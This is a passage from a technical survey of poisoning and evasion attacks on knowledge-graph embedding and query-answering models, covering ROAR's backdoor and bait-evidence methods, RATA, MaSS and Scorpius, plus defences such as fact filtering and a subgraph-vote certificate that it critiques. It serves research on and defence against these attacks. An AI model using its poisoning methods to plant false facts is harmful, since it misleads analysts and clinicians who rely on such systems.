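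Zhou and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, the highest being against TransE on WN18RR, with almost no loss of accuracy on the original task. The example commands in their published code use three clients, TransE and FedE. If the 100% comes from a similar set-up, one malicious client would have made up a third of the participants, and the result may not carry over to a larger federation. The success rate also can't be compared with the falls in MRR from earlier attacks, because it measures whether the model accepted false facts, not how far true ones dropped in the ranking.

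### Queries with several steps

Link prediction fills one blank in one triple, but many practical questions need several triples, some of which contain entities that the user can't name. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give the example of a security analyst who asks how to stop a piece of malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and floods websites with traffic. The analyst doesn't know which malware it is, and the answer is an entity directly linked to it in the graph.

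The attacked systems answer such a question by computing a vector for it. Each relation has its own small neural network. One maps the vector for BusyBox to where malware that targets it should be, and another maps the vector for flooding attacks to where malware that launches them should be. An intersection network merges the two results into an estimate for the unknown malware, and a further relation network maps that estimate to a vector for the remedy. The system returns the entities closest to this final vector, so it can answer even when some of the triples are missing.

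Lowering the rank of one target triple affects one prediction, but in the backdoor attack described by Xi and colleagues, the attacker tries to control the answer to every query that contains a chosen pattern, such as "targets BusyBox". In their example, the attacker wants the system to recommend resetting passwords, which is useless against Brickerbot, malware that permanently disables devices. Xi and colleagues also describe targeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

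Their method, ROAR, can poison the graph, mislead the query, or do both. For poisoning, the attacker first searches for entity vectors that minimise

(average distance from queries with the pattern to the wanted answer) + λ × (average distance from other queries to their true answers)

The second term keeps the rest of the system working so that the attack goes unnoticed. The attacker then looks for facts that would produce these vectors, considering only combinations of entity types and relations that already occur in the graph, and adds the 100 facts that fit best. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) had already described optimising vectors first and then finding facts to match.

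An attacker can mislead the query without changing the graph. For example, a malware writer can make the malware show an extra behaviour, which the analyst observes and adds to the query. ROAR chooses up to two such pieces of "bait evidence" that pull the query's vector towards the answer the attacker wants. This is an evasion attack, which is hardly possible against plain KGE models.

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a graph of cyber threats with 996,000 facts, a medical graph with 5.6 million, and graphs from Freebase and WordNet. They also adapted two attacks on link prediction, one from Zhang's group (2019) and a relation-pattern attack from Bhardwaj's group (2021). The table shows the share of queries for which the attacker's answer reached the top five.

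| Query asks for | No attack | Better of the two adapted attacks | ROAR, poisoned facts | ROAR, bait evidence | ROAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Remedy for a vulnerability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase entity | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
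| WordNet entity | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction highlights the result of 0.97 for treatments, which required both kinds of attack. This is less alarming than it looks, because the attacker's answer was throat lozenges for patients with a sore throat. The Freebase test was more difficult, because the attacker got *The Communist Manifesto* into the top five for queries about books connected with the degree of Doctor of Medicine.

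The adapted attacks did badly largely because they were designed for single links and don't transfer well to longer queries. They move the known entity in the pattern close to the wanted answer. But a query about remedies starts at BusyBox and then takes two steps, so if BusyBox is right next to the answer, those steps lead away from it. ROAR instead optimises the end point of the whole query. Targeted attacks similarly did badly in Zhao and colleagues' untargeted test.

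Bait evidence did more damage than poisoned facts in every row, and also on all six kinds of query when any wrong answer counted. For vulnerabilities, the correct answer was in the top five for 98% of queries before the targeted attack. Poisoning lowered this to 72%, bait to 22% and the combination to 6%. Xi and colleagues explain that the attacker can fit bait to each query, while the same poisoned facts have to work for all of them. However, bait also changes the question. If no known malware shows all the behaviours listed, even an exact search of a perfect graph would miss the original answer. Some of the damage therefore comes from misleading evidence in general and would affect a human analyst too.

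Attacks became weaker as the analyst's query included more separate pieces of evidence, since each one constrains the answer. They became stronger as the query's chains of relations grew longer, because every step adds approximation error and the attacker's short pattern then dominates. The backdoor attack was less effective with 200 poisoned facts than with 100, probably because the method picks facts one by one and ignores how they interfere with each other.

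ROAR needs less access than the white-box attacks on link prediction. The attacker trains a substitute system on part of the graph, using 70% of the facts for cyber threats and 50% for the others. In the Freebase and WordNet tests, using half the graph instead of all of it reduced the backdoor attack's performance by less than 0.15 in Hits@5, but performance fell sharply below about 30%. Using a different type of model for the substitute weakened the attack more. For vulnerability queries, the gain from poisoned facts alone shrank from 0.50 to 0.14.

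Xi and colleagues made the partial graphs by deleting random facts from the real one, so everything the attacker had was correct and used the right names. An attacker who assembled a substitute from security blogs would face errors and mismatched names in addition to missing facts. Xi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also rebuild a graph by sending many queries to a public interface, but they leave this to later work. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (2025) addresses this kind of graph theft.

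### Evidence of attacks outside the laboratory

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xi and colleagues report an attack on a deployed KGE system. Xi and colleagues built their threat and medical graphs from public sources and trained the query systems themselves, although they describe their tests as covering real-world applications. Yang and colleagues name companies that use graphs of medical literature to develop drugs and warn that Scorpius could affect such work, but they didn't test any company's product. They mixed the forged abstracts into their own data and never submitted one to a journal or preprint server, so their results assume that a forgery has already entered the data.

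The evidence that attackers could get that far is indirect. Xi and colleagues cite a report that machine-written threat intelligence fooled cybersecurity experts, and a 2023 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They add that threat graphs have to take in new reports quickly, which leaves little time for checking. These are good reasons to think that poisoning is feasible, but they don't show that anyone has done it. The lack of a reported case in the two papers is only weak evidence that no one has, because an operator who found a false triple would have trouble telling an attack from an extraction error.

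Openly editable graphs seem to be the easiest to poison. *MaSS* (2023) proposes a poisoning attack designed to be hard to notice, on the premise that anyone can submit malicious facts to an open graph. Wikidata accepts public edits, but a false fact affects a KGE model only if it is still there when someone copies the graph for training. To document a real attack of this kind, researchers would have to trace a deliberate edit into a training copy and show that it changed a prediction.

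## Hiding poisoned facts, detecting them and limiting their effect

A false fact does no damage if someone removes it before the next training run. Most attacks so far deal with this risk only by limiting the number of edits. Xi and colleagues cap the number of poisoned facts to make ROAR harder to notice, and Memariani and colleagues assume that tools that check facts or look for noise will miss a small number of edits. But their smallest budget is 2% of the training triples, which would be about 5,400 in a graph the size of FB15k-237, and their random swaps leave triples that often make no sense. The indirect attack of 2019 instead relies on where it makes its edits, changing facts about entities outside the target. None of these precautions makes the added fact look true.

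### A budget for implausible facts

Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, introduced RATA (Risk Aware Targeted Attacker), which assigns an exposure risk to every added fact. They assume that a moderator checks new facts with the existing KGE model, so they define this risk as 1 minus the fact's plausibility score. The attacker tries to lower the target's score as far as possible without exceeding a limit on total risk.

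The total risk can be either the sum or the maximum of the individual risks. Ten facts with plausibility 0.9 have a summed risk of 1, as do two facts with plausibility 0.5, but the maximum risk is 0.1 for the ten facts and 0.5 for the two. Using the sum therefore discourages many edits, while using the maximum allows any number of equally plausible ones.

FB15k has about 300 billion possible triples, so RATA breaks the choice into three steps. One neural network picks the head, another picks a relation for that head, and a third picks the tail, which leaves about 31,000 options in total. The networks learn by trial and error. In each trial, RATA adds facts until it runs out of risk budget or reaches 50 facts, and then receives a reward:

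(1 − 1/T + ε) × (fall in the target's score)

T is the number of steps and ε is a constant below 1. The first factor favours longer sequences, because spreading a fixed risk over more facts makes each one less conspicuous.

The default is 100 trials, and each reward depends on the target's score after training on the altered graph. An attacker who got these scores from the victim would have to plant up to 100 sets of false facts and wait for the victim to retrain after each one, which would make the attack hard to hide. Running the trials on a private copy avoids this, but requires the graph and a good guess at the victim's model.

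Banerjee and colleagues first ran the direct addition attack and CRIAGE without a risk limit, then limited RATA's risk to a percentage of the total risk of those attacks. They drew 100 targets from the 500 most plausible test facts. The table gives the targets' MRR.

| Graph and model | Clean | Direct addition | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% of the risk | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
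| FB15k, TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FB15k, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| WN18, DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

RATA needed about 80% of the risk to do as much damage as direct addition, or about 90% for targets with low plausibility. Its MRR results never matched CRIAGE's, even with the full budget. The paper attributes RATA's better results on WN18 to density, but WN18 is the sparser graph. The paper also lacks a control with random additions, which in 2019 accounted for half of direct addition's damage to TransE on WN18.

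The attacker may be able to reduce the risk of exposure only slightly because of the training loss. Under the logistic loss that CRIAGE assumes, a new fact's pull on its tail's vector is proportional to 1 minus the fact's probability. That quantity is also the fact's exposure risk, so halving the risk halves the pull. The attacker can gain only by finding facts that pull the vector in a more useful direction.

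Banerjee and colleagues also dropped the riskiest facts from the two older attacks until those attacks fitted the same budget. The older attacks' damage shrank faster than RATA's, but they had no chance to replace the dropped facts. None of the experiments included an actual detector, so they don't show how many of RATA's facts a moderator would catch.

### Plausible paths to a false conclusion

In its experiments, RATA lowers the rank of a true fact. *MaSS* instead makes a model predict a false one by adding "indicative paths". To promote the false fact (Max, affiliated_with, Joe), an attacker might add (Max, owns, Account8) and (Account8, pays, Joe), each of which could pass as an ordinary bank record.

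The paper shows theoretically that when attackers can't see the victim model, their success rate depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. If this is right, plausible facts are both less conspicuous and more effective, so MaSS avoids the trade-off that limits RATA. The 2021 composition attack instead chose intermediate links that the model scored as least plausible, which may be one reason it was weak.

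MaSS searches for paths that meet semantic constraints and leave the model's other predictions intact. Preserving those predictions hides the attack from an operator who monitors accuracy, whereas RATA tries to hide its edits from a moderator who reads incoming facts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis that uses MaSS to test a defence, reports success rates of 92.3% against TransE, 87.8% against RotatE and 89.5% against ComplEx. Guo didn't run a version without the constraints, so these rates can't be used to work out how much the constraints weaken the attack.

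### Checking facts before training

Banerjee and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet studied defences against these attacks. Four years later, the survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* found that work on KGE models still consisted mostly of attacks and that efforts to deal with them were at an early stage.

The simplest defence, which RATA anticipates, is to score each new fact and hold back the implausible ones. The scoring model must be trained before those facts are added. Training raises the scores of the facts in the graph, so a model trained on a poisoned fact will tend to rate it as plausible.

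The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 new facts are poisoned, and that the check flags 90% of the poisoned facts and 5% of the honest ones. A moderator would have to read about 509 facts to find 9 poisoned ones. Many of the flagged honest facts would be surprising ones, which are often the most useful additions to a graph.

Entity-type checks would stop many of CRIAGE's additions. Those chosen with AnyBURL are even easier to catch, because their entities have never appeared before in the same position with the same relation. A program could flag every such first appearance, but it would also flag legitimate facts, such as the first ownership record of every new bank account.

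Symmetry attacks are harder to filter. A type check would reject (Agnosticism, religion, Stanley Kubrick) but accept (Alice, works_with, Karl), since Alice and Karl are both people. ROAR's facts pass basic type checks by design.

Scorpius comes closest to a test against an informed attacker. It considers plausibility when it chooses a link, but was still much weaker against the strictest filter. A strict filter can therefore help even when the attacker plans for it, though it also raises more false alarms.

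Neither kind of check applies to deletions, which leave no triple to inspect. Banerjee and colleagues excluded deletions from RATA because papers on ordinary graphs had found them easy to detect, but Banerjee and colleagues cite no test on a knowledge graph. This matters because the deletions chosen by Bhardwaj and colleagues did far more damage than their additions. An operator can find every deletion by comparing the graph with a saved previous version. Without that copy, a deleted fact looks like any other fact missing from an incomplete graph.

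### Training on doubtful facts

An operator can reduce the influence of suspicious facts instead of removing them. Noise-aware training can do this by multiplying each fact's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, (Karl, owns, Titanic) pulls on Karl's vector a tenth as strongly as it would at full weight. Weights based on how well each fact fits the rest of the graph weaken the badly fitting facts that would otherwise pull hardest. This weighting should help less against RATA or MaSS, which search for plausible facts, and it may weaken true facts about unusual entities.

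Denoising, a related approach, tries to correct for false facts. Guo cites a denoising method for KGE models by Song and colleagues, who evaluate it with randomised smoothing. This technique makes many predictions from randomly altered inputs and uses their agreement to bound how far an attacker could change the answer. Guo gives no results for the method, including against an attacker who knows about it.

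Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* presents this and filtering out poisoned facts as directions for research. For the systems it discusses, which answer queries with several steps, adversarial training would include adversarial queries. A plain link predictor has no such queries, so its training would have to include poisoned graphs instead. Finding the worst edits for each graph would mean repeating the nested search that attackers can only approximate. Adversarial regularisation avoids this search by working on vectors, but it makes models follow rules more closely, which could help an attacker who adds facts that satisfy a rule's premises.

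### A vote among models trained on random subgraphs

Guo proposes training 100 models, each on a random part of the graph. Every triple has the same probability p, called the retention rate, of being in a given part. For a query such as (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), each model votes for the ten entities it ranks highest, and the entity with the most votes is the final prediction. The method works with any KGE model and doesn't need its internal parameters.

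The thesis also offers a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a certain budget can change the answer. If the winner's vote share v is above one half, the number of edits it should withstand is

ln(v / (1 − v)) / (2 |ln(1 − p)|), rounded down

With a vote share of 0.92 and a retention rate of 0.7, the guarantee covers one edit (2.44/2.41, rounded down). Guo states that it holds for any attack strategy.

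### Why one added fact breaks the certificate

Suppose Joe wins with 92% of the votes and an attacker adds one triple. About 30% of the random subgraphs omit the new triple. These have the same distribution as subgraphs of the clean graph, so Joe's expected share among them is still 92%. The other 70% contain the new triple, and in the worst case none of the models trained on them vote for Joe. His guaranteed share is therefore 0.3 × 92%, or 27.6%. If those models all vote for Alice, she gets at least 70% and wins.

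A real model may not react this strongly to one fact. But the certificate is supposed to cover every KGE model and every possible edit, so it has to hold in the worst case.

With a deletion, by contrast, 70% of the subgraphs contain the triple before the attack. Even if Joe gets every vote from those, he must get at least (0.92 − 0.7)/0.3, or 73%, of the votes from the rest to have 92% overall. After the deletion, no subgraph contains the triple, so Joe's share among the rest now applies to all of them, and he keeps at least 73% of the vote.

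The table repeats both calculations for other retention rates, with Joe's share at 0.92 each time.

| Retention rate | Edits withstood, by Guo's formula | Guaranteed share after one addition | Guaranteed share after one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Guo recommends retention rates from 0.7 to 0.9. At any rate of 0.5 or more, a majority isn't guaranteed after one addition, even if the original vote was unanimous. A rate of 0.3 protects against one addition, but not against the three edits the formula is supposed to cover, because 0.7³ × 0.92 is only 0.32, which is less than a majority.

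### Can the proof's assumptions save it?

The thesis gives two versions of the proof. The shorter one uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One addition at a retention rate of 0.7 creates a divergence of |ln 0.3|, or 1.20, from the clean graph's subgraphs to the poisoned graph's. Twice this figure is less than ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44, so the thesis concludes that the vote is safe. But a divergence of 0.41 is enough to allow the vote share to fall from 0.92 to 0.5, so Joe could still lose with a divergence of 1.20.

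The longer version adapts an argument about random noise added to a model's input. The argument requires that an attack can make any given sample more likely only by a limited factor. This condition fails when the attack adds a triple, because a subgraph containing that triple has zero probability before the attack and a positive probability afterwards. The condition could hold if the sampling also inserted random triples, but Guo's method only leaves triples out. Even then, the factor would be enormous because there are billions of possible triples.

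This version also claims protection against 5 to 15 edits, but the formula can't produce those numbers from 100 votes. At a retention rate of 0.7, the formula gives one edit for 99 votes and divides by zero for 100.

The calculation for deletions assumes that each model votes for one entity, but Guo's models each vote for ten. Joe could have votes from 92% of the models and Alice from 90%, so if Joe lost a few votes after a deletion, Alice could move ahead while well over half of the models still voted for Joe. The certificate would therefore need to use the gap between the two leading entities. With one vote per model, the formula would be valid for deletions at the recommended retention rates, but stricter than necessary.

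Even then, 92 votes out of 100 are only an estimate of Joe's true share. At 95% confidence, the true share could be as low as about 0.86, and the formula then gives zero edits.

### Testing the vote against attacks

The vote may still be useful without a valid certificate. In Guo's experiments, it cut the success rate of MaSS from 92.3% to 8.7% on TransE, from 87.8% to 6.2% on RotatE and from 89.5% to 9.1% on ComplEx, possibly because a path works only if all its triples are present. At a retention rate of 0.7, a path of two planted triples is complete in 49% of the subgraphs, while an attack that needs only one triple would be present in 70%.

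Guo also tested what he calls an adaptive attack, which makes 50 edits concentrated on entities with many links. It succeeded 14.3% of the time on TransE, 11.8% on RotatE and 15.2% on ComplEx. Guo takes the TransE result as confirmation of the worst-case guarantee, although 50 edits are far more than the certificate covers. For RotatE, which gave the most stable rankings, the average vote share was only 0.71, so under the formula the certificate covers zero edits for a typical query. Guo acknowledges that the guarantee is vacuous for such queries.

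An attacker who knew about the vote could exploit the sampling more directly by planting several separate paths to the same false conclusion. With three paths of two triples each, at least one would be complete in about 87% of the subgraphs. Concentrating edits on well-connected entities doesn't test this strategy.

The reported results also don't include the ensemble's accuracy on a clean graph. The loss of accuracy could be large when facts are scarce, because at a retention rate of 0.7 an entity with two triples loses both in 9% of subgraphs. Training the 100 models took 18 hours on one GPU. Guo reports a 97.1% detection rate on a graph of cyber threats with 50 poisoned triples, but no false-alarm rate.

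Dividing the graph's triples into separate groups would give a valid guarantee against both additions and deletions. A fixed rule would assign each triple to one of five groups, and a separate model trained on each group would vote for one entity. An added or deleted triple could then change only one vote, so a unanimous answer would withstand any two edits. However, each model would be trained on only a fifth of the triples, which is fewer than four per entity in FB15k-237 and fewer than one for every two entities in WN18RR.

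## What the attack experiments have in common and what they leave untested

The table compares the main attacks that work by changing a link predictor's training triples.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Edits | Goal | Models attacked | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect (2019) | Trained vectors | 1 to 60 per target | Degrade | TransE, TransR, RESCAL | FB15k, WN18 |
| CRIAGE (2019) | Trained vectors | 1 per target | Degrade | DistMult, ConvE | WN18, YAGO3-10 |
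| Instance attribution (2021) | Trained vectors | 1 per target | Degrade | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, TransE | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |
| Relation patterns (2021) | Trained vectors | 2 or 4 additions per target | Degrade | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, TransE | WN18RR, FB15k-237, WN18 |
| RATA (2021) | The target's score after each trial | Up to 50 additions, within a risk limit | Degrade | TransE, DistMult | FB15k, WN18 |
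| AnyBURL (2022) | Training graph | 1 per target | Degrade | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |
| Untargeted rules (2024) | Training graph | 5% to 25% of all triples | Lower overall accuracy | TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and four others | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |
| Scorpius (2024) | Graph, a KGE model and a way to publish text | 1 forged abstract | Promote | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE | Medline graph |
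| LLMAtKGE (2025) | Training graph and entity names | 1 per target | Degrade | DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, TransE | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |

Public code exists for CRIAGE, for both 2021 attacks by Bhardwaj's group and for LLMAtKGE, but not for the direct attack or the untargeted one.

### How much of the fall comes from the test itself?

In the instance-attribution experiments, deleting about a hundred random facts from anywhere in FB15k-237 lowered DistMult's MRR on the targets from 1.00 to 0.68. The best attack lowered it to 0.56. On WN18RR, the same kind of random deletion left MRR at 0.97.

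The random edits themselves probably did not cause the fall to 0.68. Three studies added random facts near TransE's targets in a graph from Freebase, and the fall was by far the largest in the study that added the fewest.

| How the experimenters chose targets | Graph | Random facts added | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | FB15k-237 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Ranked in the top ten | FB15k-237 | Up to 10,718 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
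| At random | FB15k | 800 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Choosing only targets that rank first makes MRR fall after retraining, even without an attack. Suppose that the true answer ranks first in every training run for 50 test queries, and that for 100 others it scores so close to a rival that either may rank first. In the first run, the true answer ranks first for all 50 stable queries and about 50 of the close ones. These 100 queries become the targets, with an MRR of 1. After retraining, the true answer still ranks first for the stable targets, but it falls to second for about 25 of the close ones. MRR is now (75 + 25 × 0.5)/100, or about 0.88. The true answers to about 25 other close queries have risen from second to first, but they don't count because they weren't targets.

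Retraining on the unedited graph and ranking the same targets again would measure this selection effect. The 2021 paper has no such control. Betz and colleagues included one in a 2022 study, and the MRR of DistMult's targets on FB15k-237 fell to 0.865. If the effect was similar in the 2021 paper, selection explains a little under half of the fall to 0.68.

Most of the rest probably comes from the faulty filter in the 2021 program, which put other test triples back into the ranking. FB15k-237 is especially susceptible to this fault because it has 1.4 test triples per entity, compared with 0.07 in WN18RR. It probably also has more test triples that score close to their competitors, since DistMult ranked only 6% of its test triples first (1,183 of 20,438), compared with 38% on WN18RR (1,109 of 2,924).

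The same problem may affect the 2025 results. The next table gives MRR on FB15k-237 after deleting one random fact near each target.

| Study | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Betz and colleagues, 2022, with the filter corrected | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues used only targets that all four of their models ranked first. This should have left fewer targets ranked first by chance, and so a smaller fall in scores, yet their figures are almost the same as those from 2021. AnyBURL's deletions show the same gap, leaving DistMult at 0.82 in the 2022 paper and 0.63 in the 2025 one. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 evaluation still used the faulty filter, though the paper doesn't describe its filtering. If so, its MRR figures for FB15k-237 are all too low.

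The correction changes the conclusion for the dense graph, FB15k-237. The 2021 paper reports that its best deletions cut DistMult's MRR on this graph by 44%. Under the corrected protocol, MRR was 0.865 after retraining alone and 0.817 after the best white-box deletions, a fall of about 6%. On WN18RR, MRR fell from 0.992 to 0.237, or 76%, nearly the same as the 75% reported in 2021.

### How many of the deletions remove a mirror image?

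Reversed facts may explain most of the large drops in performance on WN18RR. When a target fact has a symmetric relation, the training graph often contains the same fact with its two entities swapped. An attack that deletes the swapped fact removes a copy of the answer rather than exploiting a subtle dependence between facts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues list the relations of the deleted facts only for TransE, which ranked only 15 test triples first. All 15 have one-way relations such as has_part, so deleting reversed copies of those triples can't explain why deletions chosen by cosine similarity lowered TransE's MRR to 0.56.

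For the multiplicative models, the evidence is indirect but fairly strong. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE each ranked between 1,106 and 1,198 of WN18RR's test triples first. TransE missed roughly 1,100 of these, but it isn't generally that much worse, since on FB15k-237 it ranked 1,223 triples first, more than DistMult or ConvE. The triples it missed on WN18RR are therefore probably mostly facts with symmetric relations, which TransE handles badly. AnyBURL's rule for relatedForm has a confidence of 0.92, so about 92% of the training facts with that relation also appear in the training graph with their two entities swapped. The swapped versions of most test facts with that relation should be there too.

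The control with random deletions near the target fits this account. Betz and colleagues found that random deletions lowered DistMult's MRR by 0.076 beyond the effect of retraining, while the best deletions lowered it by 0.755, about ten times as much. We would expect roughly this ratio if each target depended on one critical fact and a random choice found it one time in ten. An average WN18RR entity appears in 4.3 training facts, so a target's two entities have about eight neighbouring facts. The mirror image is the obvious candidate for the critical fact because of the symmetric relations, but this calculation can't confirm it.

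Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their additions had little effect on WN18RR. Three methods of choosing a false entity produced similar results, which they attribute to the strong support that "inverse relations" give the target. WN18RR has no inverse relations, so the support presumably comes from symmetric ones.

Mirror images therefore probably account for most of the success against multiplicative models on WN18RR. Counting how often the deleted fact is the target's mirror image would settle the question, and would be easy with the public 2021 code. The same script could report MRR separately for targets with and without a mirror image in the training graph. The results for targets without one would show how well the attacks find less obvious evidence.

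### Influence functions at 0.22 and 0.86

On WN18RR, deletions chosen by influence functions lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.22 in the 2021 paper but only to 0.86 in the 2025 comparison, the same as random deletions did there. The two papers' results for DistMult and ComplEx differ by at most 0.02.

A different set of targets can't explain a gap this large. In the 2025 comparison, AnyBURL lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.22 by deleting one fact per target, so the targets were just as vulnerable as before. The influence functions failed to find the right facts to delete.

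One possible cause is reciprocal relations, which the 2021 version of ConvE lacked. With them, a fact and its mirror image would have different gradients, and influence functions might fail to identify the mirror image. The estimate of the inverse Hessian also depends on settings the experimenter has to tune, and poor settings could make the ranking of facts almost random.

The 2025 results labelled as influence functions look more like the 2021 results for feature distance, a much simpler measure. Each cell gives MRR and then Hits@1 after deletions.

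| Method and paper | ConvE, WN18RR | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, WN18RR | TransE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, 2021 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.52 |
| Feature distance, 2021 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.46 |
| Influence functions, 2025 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.46 |

Both FB15k-237 results match feature distance exactly, and the 2025 paper's introduction describes the 2021 attacks as comparing the embeddings of triples. A mix-up between the two measures would explain the failure on ConvE. But the matches could be a coincidence, and the DistMult and ComplEx results on FB15k-237 are closer to the 2021 figures for influence functions than to those for feature distance. The paper also doesn't state whether its figures for older attacks come from new runs. Until someone checks the code, the 0.86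 figure is poor evidence that influence functions fail on ConvE.

The victim models also differ between studies. Li and colleagues required TransE to rank every target first. With the 2021 version of TransE, that would have left at most 15 targets on WN18RR, none with a symmetric relation. Yet both of their published WN18RR cases use derivationally_related_form, which is symmetric. Their Hits@1 figures also include 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19, while 15 targets ranked in two directions would allow only steps of about 0.03 in a single run. Their TransE therefore probably ranked many more triples first. Even the two 2021 papers from Bhardwaj's group used different victims. ComplEx had an MRR of 0.34 over the whole FB15k-237 test set in the instance-attribution paper but 0.24 in the relation-pattern paper.

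### Are translational models harder to attack?

In the 2021 comparison on WN18RR, the best deletions left TransE at 0.54 and the multiplicative models at between 0.17 and 0.28. TransE therefore looks much more robust, but it was tested on 15 targets, none of which had a reversed counterpart to delete.

On FB15k-237, where each model had at least 900 first-ranked triples to draw from, the advantage disappears. For TransE, the best deletions lowered MRR by 0.13 more than random deletions from anywhere in the graph did. The difference was 0.12 for DistMult, 0.10 for ConvE and 0.09 for ComplEx. The filter may distort all four figures, but there is no sign that scoring triples by translation makes a model safer.

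Some attacks seem to work better on one family of models. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the direct deletions of 2019 work on additive models but not on multiplicative ones, perhaps because the benefit score is a difference between two scores. Their conclusion holds for DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, where the attack did no better than random deletions near the target, leaving MRR at 0.88 and 0.86. On FB15k-237, however, it lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.59, about as far as influence functions did. And in the original experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it did the most damage to RESCAL, which is multiplicative.

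A better explanation may be that the benefit score doesn't correct for vector length. With a weight of 1, it reduces to a dot product of gradients for DistMult and ComplEx. The feature dot product, which also favours long vectors, failed on the same graph with almost the same results (0.89 and 0.85). Vector length doesn't explain why RESCAL did so badly in 2019, but those experiments used WN18, where inverse facts make deletions easier.

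Comparisons between other classes of model also depend on the metric. Zhao and colleagues measure robustness as Hits@10 after an attack divided by Hits@10 before it. After their additions to WN18RR, DistMult kept 90% of its Hits@10 but only 62% of its MRR. Zhao and colleagues found that R-GCN withstood additions best on both graphs, and conclude that the robustness of graph neural networks depends heavily on the graph's density.

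### Deletions, additions and density

With one edit per target, deletions do far more damage than additions. Against DistMult on WN18RR, the best deletions in the instance-attribution experiments lowered MRR by 0.62 more than random deletions near the target did. For additions, the difference was 0.10.

Additions are stronger when they support a false answer, as in the symmetry attacks and Scorpius. The common finding that deletions are stronger therefore applies mainly to attacks meant to weaken the true answer.

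Additions are also easier for an outsider to make than deletions. Someone who publishes a false abstract can add a triple to a graph but usually can't remove one that other papers support. So the most effective edits in the experiments are often the hardest for a real attacker to make.

All the studies that compare a WordNet graph with a Freebase graph find that targeted attacks do more damage on WordNet. The usual explanation is that WordNet is sparser, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the median target had far fewer neighbouring facts in WN18RR than in FB15k-237. But WN18RR also has more symmetric facts, only 11 relations and less exposure to the filter fault, so comparing the two graphs can't show how much density matters.

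Researchers could test density separately by deleting random facts from FB15k-237 until it is as sparse as WN18RR and then repeating the attacks. Deletions should become nearly as damaging as they are on WN18RR if density is the main cause, but the difference between the graphs should remain if mirror images matter more. Memariani and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect of changing the training data depends on the graph's structure as well as on the model, which is a good reason to vary the two separately.

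### Chosen edits and plain noise

Random errors are a useful baseline for judging an attack. *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies changes that have no particular target. Li and colleagues summarise these changes as replacing entities or relations in triples, altering the training labels and modifying the model's parameters directly. *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* covers the same three kinds of change, with five models and five datasets.

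*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* states that a deliberate attack and noise "can both equally degrade the performance" of a model. This may hold for average accuracy on a dense graph, but it is misleading for a chosen target on a sparse graph.

Zhao and colleagues' random deletions allow a rough comparison with targeted ones. Randomly removing a tenth of FB15k-237, about 27,200 triples, lowered DistMult's MRR over all test triples by 7%. Under the protocol of Betz and colleagues, one well-chosen deletion per target lowered the targets' MRR by about 6%. One chosen deletion therefore harmed its target about as much as randomly deleting a tenth of the graph harmed an average triple. On WN18RR, random deletions at the same rate lowered MRR by 10%, while one chosen deletion per target lowered the targets' MRR by 76%.

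The two kinds of study also suggest different defences. An operator worried about extraction errors needs a model whose accuracy declines slowly as errors accumulate, while one worried about Karl needs predictions that don't depend on any single fact. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model has this second property. Some methods may help with noise but not with Karl. *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Memariani, Röder and colleagues, 2025) examines soft labels, which replace the usual training labels of 0 and 1 with values in between. Soft labels make a model less certain of each training fact, but they don't add a second source of evidence for a prediction that rests on one.

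### Conditions that few experiments cover

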